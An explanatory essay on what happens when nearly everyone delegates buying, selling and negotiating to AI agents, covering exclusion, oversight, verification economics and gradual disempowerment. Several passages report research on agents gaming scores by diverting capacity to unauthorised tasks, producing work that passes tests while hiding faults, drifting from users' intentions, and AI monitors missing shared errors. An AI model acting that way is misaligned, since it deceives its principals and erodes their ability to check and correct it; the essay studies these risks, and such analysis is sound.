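# When nearly everyone delegates to AI agents: from exclusion to loss of oversight

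## The exclusion problem and the question universal delegation raises

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as buying, booking or negotiating, to pursue a goal someone has given it. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. In *The Future of Agentic AI*, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four UK regulators, describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on behalf of users. Much of the worry about such agents concerns people who do not have one, which is a separate question from what happens once nearly everyone does.

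A woman is selling a used bicycle worth about £200 (the case and its prices are invented). Most people looking for a bicycle that week have an AI agent searching for them, but she has no agent. She posts two photographs and a three-line description, then goes to work. Within minutes, the buyers' agents go through several hundred listings, drop those that give no frame size, and send offers that expire after 15 minutes. When she checks her phone at six, four offers have expired. A week later she sells the bicycle for £140. Nobody cheats her or bars her from the site, but she is at a disadvantage as an unassisted person, someone who deals with AI-run markets or institutions without an AI system of her own. This disadvantage is the exclusion problem.

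She could pay to get rid of it. Laurito and colleagues use the term "gate tax" for the cost of the AI help a person needs to compete on equal terms. In their experiments, language models chose between texts written by people and texts written by other models.

Now suppose she has an agent like everybody else's. She tells it to get at least £160 and to have the bicycle gone by Sunday. Overnight it rewrites the listing and deals with nineteen buyers' agents, and in the morning she reads that the bicycle has sold for £185, with collection on Saturday. This is agent-to-agent exchange, in which AI agents act on both sides and no person takes part in between. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, uses almost the same example, in which a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent over a second-hand bicycle without checking back with the buyer. Loupia reports that Anthropic,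 the company behind the Claude models, has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it sends its own agents into such bargaining. Anthropic has also run a trial market of this kind among its staff, called Project Deal.

### Following and steering

The seller is £45 better off than she was without an agent, but she knows very little about the sale. Another buyer's agent may have offered £195 and then dropped out over the collection date. Her agent may have revealed that she wanted the bicycle gone by Sunday, which the other side could use to negotiate a lower price.

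Oversight is a principal's ability both to follow what an agent does and to steer it. Following means knowing what the agent did and why, and steering means being able to change what it does, stop it or reverse what it has done. A principal can have one ability without the other. For example, she might have a full log of nineteen negotiations but no way to cancel the sale, or be able to cancel it but not know when she should.

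Both abilities apply to her own dealings and to the collective outcome, meaning a price, norm or pattern that many agents produce together and no single principal chose. Suppose used bicycles across the city settle at £185 because most agents run on the same few models and use the same recent sales as their benchmark. She could not learn this from the log of her own sale, and no instruction to her own agent would change the price.

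| | One person's own dealings | The collective outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Following** | Does she know which offers her agent turned down, and why it took £185? | Can anyone tell why bicycles across the city now go for about £185? |
| **Steering** | Can she raise the minimum price midway, halt the talks or undo the sale? | Can sellers, the marketplace or a regulator move that price if it serves people badly? |

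Even in ordinary online shopping, people who delegate to an agent find it hard to follow their own dealings. Someone who searches Amazon in person sees sponsored and ordinary listings side by side and can scroll past the advertisements. Someone who sends an agent gets a short list with a sentence of explanation. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) point out in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* that this shopper never sees the products the agent dropped and cannot tell whether quality or a seller's payment decided the ranking. Their opinion piece somewhat overstates the advantage of the old results page, since few people scroll very far, though shoppers who stop at the first page at least know there are more results.

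A pattern across many purchases is even harder to see from a single purchase. Candelon and colleagues cite an exercise from December 2025 in which Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, two US advocacy groups, had 437 volunteers buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one Safeway in Washington, the volunteers saw four different prices for the same dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79. Instacart said the tests were limited and randomised and used no personal data, and it ended them within two weeks of the report. The price differences came from one company's deliberate tests, so they are not strictly a collective outcome. But they show why a perfect record of one's own purchase may not help, since they came to light only because hundreds of people compared receipts.

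The fullest official statement on steering is *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator. The CMA warns that people who delegate for long enough may defer too readily to their agents and grow less able to scrutinise or intervene, unless designers build in clear boundaries, prompts and ways to override. It also warns that competition may weaken across a market when several businesses leave pricing to agents that learn from and react to one another, even if the businesses never communicate. A shopper's agent can refuse a price in such a market but cannot restore competition. The CMA presents both problems as risks and does not measure how often either occurs.

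If principals keep formal authority over their agents but can no longer follow or steer them effectively, the result is hollowed-out oversight. The bicycle seller would still own the account, set the minimum price and carry the legal responsibility, but in practice she would no longer make the decisions.

This is a loss only if she had the ability before. A woman who sold her bicycle through a newspaper advertisement in 1995 knew all about her own sale but had almost no say in the going rate. As Candelon and colleagues recall, Friedrich Hayek's defence of markets even counted it as a strength that prices emerge from countless decisions and belong to no one. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy observed that this anonymity makes market outcomes bearable because there is nobody to blame. So one's own dealings should be compared with those of a person who did the haggling herself, and collective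 outcomes with those of a market that no individual steered either.

Agents could even make collective outcomes easier to steer. Candelon and colleagues argue that a price set by software can be traced to an identifiable source, and they cite the US Justice Department's suit against RealPage, whose program landlords used to set rents. When a handful of companies supply the agents for a whole market, a regulator knows whom to contact. Within companies, however, Candelon and colleagues expect responsibility to disappear along a chain of individually defensible decisions, until everyone involved can say in good faith that they decided nothing.

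### Two answers about universal delegation

Universal delegation means that nearly everyone has an agent handle most of their dealings. There are two answers to how this would affect the bicycle seller and people like her.

The hopeful one is that universal adoption ends exclusion. She lost because the other side had an agent and she did not. If everyone has an agent, no one is left at that disadvantage. She might even end up better off than before agents existed. *Agentic AI and consumers* notes that finding good deals, switching providers and pursuing complaints weigh most on households with little time, confidence or capacity, and that these households therefore get worse results from markets. An agent that does this work in the background would help them most.

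For this to hold, the gap in prices and acceptances between assisted and unassisted people has to close as adoption spreads and stay closed. If it reopens between people with good agents and people with poor ones, exclusion continues in another form. The gate tax has to fall to a level poor households can afford. Markets also have to let the agents in, which some have resisted. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser that can place orders for its user, and a federal judge blocked the browser. Candelon and colleagues report that an appeals court vacated that order in August 2026 on the ground that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers. The underlying case continues.

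The other answer is that universal adoption would give everyone access but leave nobody able to see or change what the agents do. This worry is part of a broader argument about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any sudden takeover.

Evidence for this answer would be principals who get decent prices yet cannot say what their agents did, miss serious errors in the record, or find them too late to undo them. At the collective level, evidence would be prices or norms that persist even though most of the principals affected would reject them, and that no marketplace or regulator manages to change. Ignorance alone should not count. People who buy a house seldom read every search their solicitor orders, but they remain in charge if they, or someone answerable to them, can catch important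 mistakes and act on them. A finding that people rarely check but still catch such mistakes would therefore be evidence against this answer.

The two answers can both be right. Agents could get everyone similar prices and still leave everyone unable to tell how well they are doing. The answers could also both be wrong, or fail in the worst combination, where people with poor agents do badly and cannot tell.

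Much of the disagreement is about whether a good result is enough if the person doesn't know why she got it. The seller may be content with £185, but she can judge that price only against what the agent reports. If the agent turned down £195, the sale looks the same to her. So even someone who cares only about results needs somebody to be able to follow the dealings, because otherwise the results could get worse for years before anyone noticed.

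### How far delegation had gone by December 2026

In December 2026, delegation to AI agents was far from universal, though access to personal agents was growing fast. On 8 September, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent "built for everyone", according to the title of its announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. That is a little under 3% of the two countries' population.

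Setting up an agent also doesn't mean handing it most of one's dealings. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that a quarter of adopters used Muse daily and that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports internal figures from some weeks after the launch, when over 4 million people used Muse in some way and over 3 million of them gave it at least one prompt a week.

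OpenAI's rival product, Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots, which had required a $100 plan, to subscribers paying $20 a month and extended it to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

At these prices, the gate tax looks low and falling. Muse is free for consumers unless they want more use or more advanced models, so a gap could still open between better and worse agents. Businesses would pay for the free version through a fee Meta plans to charge when Muse helps them complete a sale. Osmonbekov notes that this arrangement gives Meta more influence over which sellers consumers discover. The bicycle seller's free agent would then come from a company with its own stake in who trades with whom.

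Meta is developing the Personal Agent Protocol with Shopify, Walmart and others, as a standard for consumers' agents to deal securely with businesses' agents. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, expects uneven adoption among businesses at first, because many are wary of giving up their customer relationships. The company says it is building capacity to serve more than a billion people within the next few years, according to a Ukrainian report on the same earnings call, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Sizov, 2026).

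Surveys suggest that near-universal delegation is still far off. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (February 2026), only 49% of US adults said they used even AI chatbots. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) covers a report by the consultancy Accenture, which found that one in ten consumers trust agents to complete transactions without their approval. The share who have actually let an agent do so may well be smaller.

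The most detailed figures come from the UK and concern money management. In April 2026, before Muse or Dots existed, the polling firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 adults for *AI Consumer Research*, a study commissioned by the country's financial regulator, the FCA. It asked whether they would use AI services with increasing degrees of independence. For AI that only makes recommendations, 36% said they definitely or probably would. That fell to 30% for AI that acts but asks permission each time, and to 20% for AI that acts alone within goals set in advance.

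Actual use was far lower. About 16% used AI for any personal finance task, mostly to summarise information or suggest what to do. Of that group, 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software, which is about 2% of everyone surveyed. Most of those who used AI to choose a financial product still checked its advice against other sources.

Many respondents shared the worries about oversight. Fifty-nine percent were highly concerned about losing control over their money, and 55% were highly concerned that AI would make it harder to understand how decisions about their finances are made. Nearly a quarter said nothing would persuade them to use AI to manage money.

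Willingness to let AI act alone also varied widely between groups. It was 27% among people aged 18 to 24 and 7% among those aged 75 and over, and 25% in households with incomes above £100,000 and 14% in those below £15,000. Financially vulnerable people were more willing than average, at 28%, so people in greater need are not always more reluctant. But if stated willingness predicts who adopts first, old and poor people will be over-represented among those without agents for some time, while more and more of those they deal with will have one.

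## Economic models of adoption and of checking

The hope that universal delegation ends exclusion rests on simple arithmetic, as an invented example shows. Two people make equally good offers for a prize worth 100, such as a contract or a tenancy, and an AI system picks the winner. An agent costs 5. If both people have an agent, or neither does, each wins half the time. If only one has an agent, that person wins 70% of the time. Laurito and colleagues found that AI systems do prefer AI-written text, but the 70% is invented.

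Suppose a share *a* of people have agents and rivals meet at random. An unassisted person expects 30 against an assisted rival and 50 against an unassisted one, an average of 50 − 20*a*. An assisted person expects 50 and 70 respectively, an average of 70 − 20*a*, or 65 − 20*a* after paying for the agent.

| Share of people with an agent | Unassisted person expects | Assisted person expects | Assisted person expects if the agent also saves effort worth 10 |
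|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 50 | 65 | 75 |
| Half | 40 | 55 | 65 |
| Almost everybody | 30 | 45 | 55 |

At every level of adoption, a person with an agent does 15 better than a person without one, so everyone gets one. Everyone then ends up with 45, down from 50 before agents existed. Nobody loses to a better-equipped rival any more, but everyone now pays the gate tax, and the contest is no more even than it was at the start. The last holdout gets 30, so refusing to pay the tax would leave them worse off.

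People face the same trap in *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a model of how societies come to depend on AI. Each person's results are measured against a benchmark that rises as others use more AI, so each has a reason to keep using it even though all of them would prefer a world with less of it.

A monopoly seller of agents could make the trap much worse. An agent adds 20 to a person's expected winnings whatever other people do, so the seller could charge 19, still sell to everybody and leave each of them with 31. Competition should prevent this, and a free agent such as Muse would put everyone back at 50. Much of the fee is a transfer to the agent company rather than a loss to the economy. The real cost is the computing and labour used to run the agents.

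If an agent also saves its user effort worth 10, everyone ends at 55, which is better than if no one had an agent. People adopt whenever an agent costs less than 20 plus the value of the saved effort, but universal adoption makes them better off only when the agent costs less than the saved effort is worth. High adoption is therefore weak evidence that agents have made people better off. Better matches between buyers and sellers would be a real gain, but a higher win rate against one's neighbour would not, because the neighbour loses the same amount.

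The gain may also shrink as adoption spreads. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), the quality of AI output can rise with adoption at first but falls beyond some threshold, because heavy use multiplies errors while people lose the ability to spot them. Each person still does better by adopting, so adoption continues past the point where it helps. The threshold is an assumption, and nobody knows where it would lie for shopping or job applications.

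### Unequal agents

Everyone in the example has the same agent, but real agents differ. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) uses its title to mean the disparities in power and outcomes that may result from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number.

Access depends partly on price, but language barriers, limited digital skills and local rules also keep people out, and some people refuse to use agents on principle. An agent's quality includes the intelligence, speed and reliability of its underlying model, the outside systems it can use, and its disposition. For example, an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. The number of agents matters because someone with fifty can try many approaches to a task at once, though the extra benefit drops sharply if the agents are very similar.

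The invented example can also include a premium agent, which costs 9 instead of 5 and wins 60% of the time against a basic one. When half the population has the premium version, its users expect 46 and basic users expect 40. People then compete to upgrade, and those who can't afford the extra 4 lose out. If everyone upgrades, each person expects 41.

Sharp and colleagues expect something like broad access to basic agents, with continued inequality in the most valuable uses. They also allow that a basic agent may handle most routine jobs well enough that a premium one would add little. People with few alternatives are likely to depend on their agents most, so a bad agent or an outage would hurt them more.

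Supporters of agent markets propose a guaranteed basic service, or credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) doubts that either will be easy to achieve. Matching by ability would also keep people with weak agents from buying what the owners of strong ones sell. But the paper leaves open whether agentic inequality is worse than existing kinds, and it expects agents to reduce online platforms' power over their users.

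### What it costs to check an agent

The models discussed so far assume that every agent does what its user wants. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) study an economy where checking this is expensive. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human breadth.) They argue that AI lowers the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of verifying it.

In the model, firms hand a task to an agent when the agent costs less than a person's wage. This is safe only if someone can also verify the result for less than the verification is worth. The main definitions follow, with some symbols simplified.

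| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Cost to automate a task | c_A = i / K, where i is the task's difficulty from 0 to 1 and K is computing power combined with accumulated knowledge |
| Cost to verify a task | c_H = w × t / S, where w is the wage, t the delay before the true result shows and S the stock of human experience |
| Agent measurability | m_A = share of tasks where c_A is below w |
| Human measurability | m_H = share of tasks where c_H is below B, the most anyone will pay for verification |
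| Measurability gap | Δm = m_A − m_H |
| Verifiable share | s_v = share of tasks that pass both tests |

The delay t matters so much because whoever vouches for a result carries the risk until the outcome is known. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment can look fine for years. Experience makes checking easier because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. The bicycle seller can check most of her sale within days, once the buyer has paid and collected the bicycle, but she may have to wait thirty years to find out whether her agent chose a good pension.

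The two tests divide all work into four zones. The numbers below are invented and sort ten tasks.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: 4 tasks | Runaway Risk Zone: 3 tasks |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: 1 task | Pure Tacit Zone: 2 tasks |

Here agents can profitably do 0.7 of the tasks and people can afford to verify 0.5, so the measurability gap is 0.2. The verifiable share is 0.4. The gap understates the problem because three tasks in ten are in the risk zone, but the subtraction offsets one of them with the artisan task. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can even be negative, and that the danger comes from the size of the risk zone.

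### Why the gap widens

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row of the table to the top. If human experience stayed the same, some of those tasks would move into the safe zone. Catalini and colleagues expect experience to fall, which would move tasks from left to right.

The first reason is called the missing junior loop. People become experts by doing routine work, which agents take over. In the simplest version, experience grows with hours of routine work and deliberate practice and fades at a constant rate d, so it settles at (hours of work + hours of practice) / d. If total hours halve, experience eventually halves too, and at a given wage every check then costs twice as much.

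The codifier's curse affects people who are already experts. When a lawyer corrects an agent's draft contract, the correction keeps the current work safe, but it also gives the next agent an example to learn from and so makes later automation cheaper. A lawyer who refuses to make corrections gains little, because a competitor will take the fee and supply them.

Agents also drift away from what people want when nobody corrects them. Catalini and colleagues measure alignment, the degree to which agents pursue human intentions, by a number τ between 0 and 1. With steady oversight time T and a positive gap, it settles at

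τ = T / (T + η × Δm),

where η is the agents' tendency to drift. Take the gap of 0.2 from the ten tasks, and suppose η is 1 and people spend a tenth of their time on oversight. Alignment then settles at one third. With half their time on oversight, it would be about 0.71.

Unverified work by misaligned agents is what they call the "Trojan Horse" externality:

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L,

where L is the total amount of agent labour. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. In this formula s_v means the verified share of the work agents actually do, which is four tasks in seven in the example. With alignment at one third, X_A comes to two sevenths of all agent labour, or about 29%. This work passes its tests and hits its targets, so it looks like output until the hidden faults appear. Examples include software with a buried security flaw and a tutoring program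 that keeps students happy by giving them the answers.

If X_A grows faster than useful production, the result is a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output is high but little of it is worth having. Three measures can prevent this. Observability tools reduce the cost of verification by turning an agent's behaviour into signals that an expert can read quickly. Accelerated mastery replaces lost apprenticeships with simulated practice, so people still gain experience. Graceful degradation lowers η by having agents fall back on cautious behaviour when oversight fails.

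### What the result depends on

Some of the pessimism comes from how the model is built. It counts only verified agent labour as production, so a job that an agent does properly adds nothing if it goes unchecked. This seems unrealistic, since the bicycle sells for £185 whether or not anyone reads the log. Catalini and colleagues also reclassify a check as execution once a machine can perform it, as with an automated software test. Verification is therefore human work by definition, so it isn't surprising that people are the bottleneck.

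The effect of experience on the cost of checking is less clear than the missing junior loop suggests. More experience lowers that cost in the main model but raises it in an extension where experts' wages rise faster than their experience. Taken literally, the extension implies that losing experts would make checking cheaper. It probably describes the difference between a senior and a junior expert better than it describes an economy that is running out of both, but the two versions still need reconciling.

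The high cost of verification may not be permanent. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how companies assemble services from many suppliers, also argues that agents often cut the cost of putting services together more than the cost of defending the result. It adds that where checking is difficult only because nobody has invested in tools for it, checking should become easier as the tools improve.

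Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) that prices might also restrain agents. In the model, an agent divides its computing capacity between its owner's work and an unauthorised task that earns it a good score, such as passing a test without solving the problem. When agents divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI work for employees to build on, so they hire less and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. The agent's objective includes profit, so it diverts less than it otherwise would.

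But diversion also encourages more diversion. It raises the chance of an economy-wide loss that would reduce profits but not the agent's score, which makes honest work less attractive to the agent. An economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly little diversion. Guesses by AI models are weak evidence for optimism about AI. The whole mechanism also fails for an agent that gives profit no weight.

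Pinter also finds that more verification does not always help. If every firm checks more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and some of the diversion returns. Moving money from AI capacity to verification can still make people better off.

The person who decides whether to check an AI system's work may skip even a feasible check if they don't bear the losses from mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI system, or give it to the system and check the result. In the paper's illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%.

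| What the worker does | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Delegates without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and catches about half of the AI's errors | 3.7 | 8.1 |

A worker who is bad at spotting errors can't reach the last row without too much effort, so the best choice is to delegate everything and check nothing. This result doesn't depend on laziness or misplaced trust. It is also best to delegate either everything or nothing, so two workers with almost the same ability can behave very differently.

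Huang and colleagues' result depends on a conflict of interest between worker and employer. When the two want the same thing, access to AI never makes the outcome worse. The bicycle seller is her own employer, so by this reasoning she delegates too much only if she misjudges her agent or if some of the harm falls on other people. Both are quite possible when everyone delegates, because she sees few of her agent's mistakes and its behaviour helps to set prices for everyone else.

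### Two hundred dealings and half an hour

In another invented example, a small trader's agent completes 200 deals a day, and each takes 3 minutes to check. Checking them all would take 10 hours, but the trader has only 30 minutes, enough to check 10 deals, or 5%. If 4 of the 200 deals are bad, a random sample of 10 includes at least one of them about 19% of the time.

The trader will find the first bad dealing after five or six days on average, and almost certainly within a month. In thirty days, the checks will catch about 6 bad dealings and miss about 114. Random checks are therefore a decent way to learn that something is wrong, but they do very little to stop it. This may be good enough if each bad dealing loses £2 and they all have the same cause. But a single ruinous dealing has a 5% chance of being checked, and even if it is, the trader may be unable to reverse it.

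Three minutes is also optimistic for anything complicated. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes how one delegated task can pass through an AI model, a data supplier, a wallet operator and other agents, so the person in charge has to monitor a whole chain. If the agent's workload grows to 2,000 dealings, the same half-hour covers 0.5% of them.

Choosing what to check helps far more than a little extra time. Suppose software flags 20 of the 200 dealings as suspicious, including 3 of the 4 bad ones. Ten random checks within those 20 would catch at least one bad dealing about 89% of the time. But the trader then depends on the flagging software.

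### Can AI check AI?

The strongest evidence that an automated check can catch more dangerous actions than human users do comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and it used to ask its user to approve risky steps. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use it and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the automated check's rate did not fall.

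Anthropic sells this product, and the testers weren't risking their own files, so careful users would probably do better than 13.6%. But only a very large correction would close the gap. The company still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes.

Catalini and colleagues object that a checker built like the agent will miss the kinds of errors the agent makes. If an agent invents something plausible, a similar model is likely to accept it. More work then appears verified while alignment gets worse. They represent this by multiplying the drift rate η by a penalty much larger than 1 whenever AI does the verification. They assume the size of the penalty, but other researchers have measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes.

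Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and compared their errors. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each 91–93% accurate but had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. These three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

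Correlated errors make a second opinion much less valuable. Two judges who are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 0.6% of cases if their errors were independent, but in nearly 5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found especially high correlations between models from the same developer, which suggests buying the checker from a different company. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different providers shared errors about as much as pairs from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of another kind of AI judge were correlated with those of language models, so using a different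 type of checker may not help much either.

Mixing strong and weak models works somewhat better. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. On one set of questions, however, the mixed panel's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). On a second set, about safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

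These experiments compare judges with one another, whereas the penalty in Catalini and colleagues' model concerns an agent and its checker. Shared errors are still a worry there, but the experiments don't measure how large the penalty should be. An AI checker can also be useful despite shared errors. The trader's own sample catches one bad dealing every five days. A checker that caught 89% of them, as Anthropic's did with dangerous commands, would stop between 3 and 4 of the 4 that occur each day, and even one that missed half would stop 2.

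About 0.44 bad dealings a day would still get past the checker, and the trader's ten random checks would find one roughly every six weeks. A better checker leaves fewer mistakes, but people then take longer to discover what kind of mistake it always misses. Random human checks of approved dealings are therefore worth continuing even when they almost never find anything, though that is when people are most tempted to stop.

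Even a perfect checker would need to be given the principal's goal. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that automatic checking reduces the human work of reviewing and correcting but not the work of specifying that goal. For example, a checker can confirm that £185 is above the seller's minimum of £160, but not whether the seller would have taken £175 from a neighbour's child, unless she has said so. Anthropic's automated check had a related weakness. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of an agent overreaching, it missed 17%, mostly because it misjudged whether the user had consented (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

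### Are sampling and liability enough?

Tax authorities audit few returns and rely on penalties to keep the rest reasonably honest. The same could work for agents. If the company that supplies an agent has to pay for the agent's bad dealings, it has a reason to prevent them. The trader can then check only a small sample of dealings, as long as the chance of catching bad ones is high enough to give the company that reason.

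With a 5% chance of detection, a penalty must be more than 20 times what the company gains from a bad dealing to deter it. If the company makes £5 by steering the trader to a worse supplier, the penalty has to exceed £100. Better targeting of checks lowers this figure. So does pooling the results, since a fault found in one trader's sample probably affects thousands of other customers. A company with a million users can't hide a common fault for long if each user checks ten dealings a day and reports the results.

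Catalini and colleagues accept much of this. They think sampling is inevitable because people can't check work as fast as machines produce it, and they want liability to make companies spend more on verification. In their model, a company spends too little whenever it pays for only part of the damage. It also keeps only part of the benefit of that spending, because its tools and discoveries make verification easier for competitors. They expect the business of guaranteeing agents' work to end up with a few firms rich enough to cover large losses. That would give the public someone to sue, but also give those firms a lot of power over which agents people can use.

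Whatever the legal rules, liability works only if someone can recognise a harm and trace it to the responsible company while that company still exists and can pay. This is possible with a bad grocery order but may not be with a badly chosen pension.

Liability is weakest for collective outcomes such as the citywide bicycle price. Checking all 200 dealings would not reveal the problem, and perhaps no single company's agent did anything wrong.

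## The gradual disempowerment argument applied to agent-to-agent exchange

The gradual disempowerment thesis concerns society-wide harms that may be nobody's fault. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and a version titled *Position* followed that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In their scenario, people permanently lose their influence even though every AI system may do roughly what its operator asked. Most other accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system that breaks free of human control.

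### The argument step by step

1. Institutions such as markets and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. People control them deliberately, by voting, buying and striking. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly without failing themselves.
2. AI can replace that work and thought. This removes the dependence and weakens deliberate control too.
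3. Competition rewards the firms, states and individuals that make the replacement, while those that hold back lose ground.
4. Institutions that no longer depend on people drift away from what people want. Where an institution already rewards harmful behaviour, AI pursues the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.

If all five premises hold, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

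The dependence in the first premise is easy to overlook because it has always been there. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. A woman can buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. Kulveit and colleagues see the same pattern in states, which need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and in the spread of ideas. Ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with them, but an idea that AI systems spread among themselves would not have this limit.

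"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Relative disempowerment could happen even if every agent's work were sound, unlike the "Hollow Economy" of Catalini and colleagues, where much of the output is worthless.

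The best historical evidence for the first premise is that states funded by oil revenue rather than taxes tend to answer less to their citizens, but it is suggestive at most. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, though it also still taxes and employs most of its adults. Pensioners are also hard to reconcile with the premise. Few of them work, yet governments court them because they vote and own property. Deliberate control may be enough when the institutions behind it are already strong, or pensioners may be safe only because their societies depend on everyone else.

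Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but thinks the premise overstates how well existing institutions work. In his review, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he argues that these institutions often serve people terribly and that modern societies get by because they produce such a large surplus.

### Bargaining power

If agents make every purchase, job application and complaint on people's behalf, people keep deliberate control, at least formally. They may even gain more, because an agent can compare more sellers and file more complaints than a busy person would. But even a loyal agent can't make an employer need the person it represents.

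A hypothetical wage negotiation shows the difference. A job is worth £50,000 a year to an employer, and the worker could earn £20,000 elsewhere, so any wage between those figures suits both. A poor negotiator might get a quarter of the way up that range, and a good agent might get halfway. Then a machine becomes available that can do the same job for £24,000.

| | Lowest wage the worker accepts | Most the employer will pay | Poor negotiator gets | Good agent gets | Perfect agent gets |
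|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No machine** | £20,000 | £50,000 | £27,500 | £35,000 | £50,000 |
| **Machine costs £24,000** | £20,000 | £24,000 | £21,000 | £22,000 | £24,000 |

After the machine arrives, a worker with a perfect agent earns less than a worker who negotiated badly did before it arrived. If the machine's cost falls to £15,000, no wage would be acceptable to both sides, so the agent has nothing to negotiate. The worker may still gain from cheaper goods, or from a share of the machine's profits if she owns part of it or the government taxes them, but none of these gains come from having an agent.

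The example also shows that universal delegation and the loss of bargaining power are separate developments. If everyone had a shopping agent and kept their jobs, employers and tax authorities would need people as much as they do today. Most of the thesis is about AI that replaces workers, while the bicycle seller's agent replaces only her effort as a seller. The two developments will probably happen together, since an agent that can negotiate for a household can also negotiate for a firm that used to employ a person to do it.

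| | What a loyal agent keeps or improves | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | Money goes to the sellers who best meet the person's stated wishes | Her share of all spending, if her income falls |
| **Job applications** | She applies everywhere she has a chance | An employer's need to hire anybody |
| **Complaints** | Far more valid complaints reach the company | The effort that showed a complaint was serious, and the employee who might have been moved by it |
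| **Strikes** | Workers can organise quickly | The cost to the employer when they stop work |

The employee in the complaints row matters more than she may seem to, because she can use her own judgement. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials, judges and soldiers apply rules with some discretion and can refuse orders, which keeps institutions tied to human values whatever the rules say. A benefits officer may overlook a form that arrives a day late because the applicant has been in hospital. In agent-to-agent exchange there is no officer, so the applicant's agent can cite every exception in the rules, but the system it deals with has no conscience to appeal to. However, some officers use their discretion to be cruel or to favour their friends, and some applicants would do better without them.

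### Understanding

People who delegate can also lose their understanding of their own affairs, which even a person with no bargaining power may still have. The premise about competition explains why they might give it up. If the bicycle seller tells her agent to consult her about each 15-minute offer, she will lose many of the buyers, even though all the agents are honest.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage for this reason. They also quote a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which fully automated companies prefer to deal with each other because they close deals faster. A firm that kept a person in the loop would then be slower and also lose business partners.

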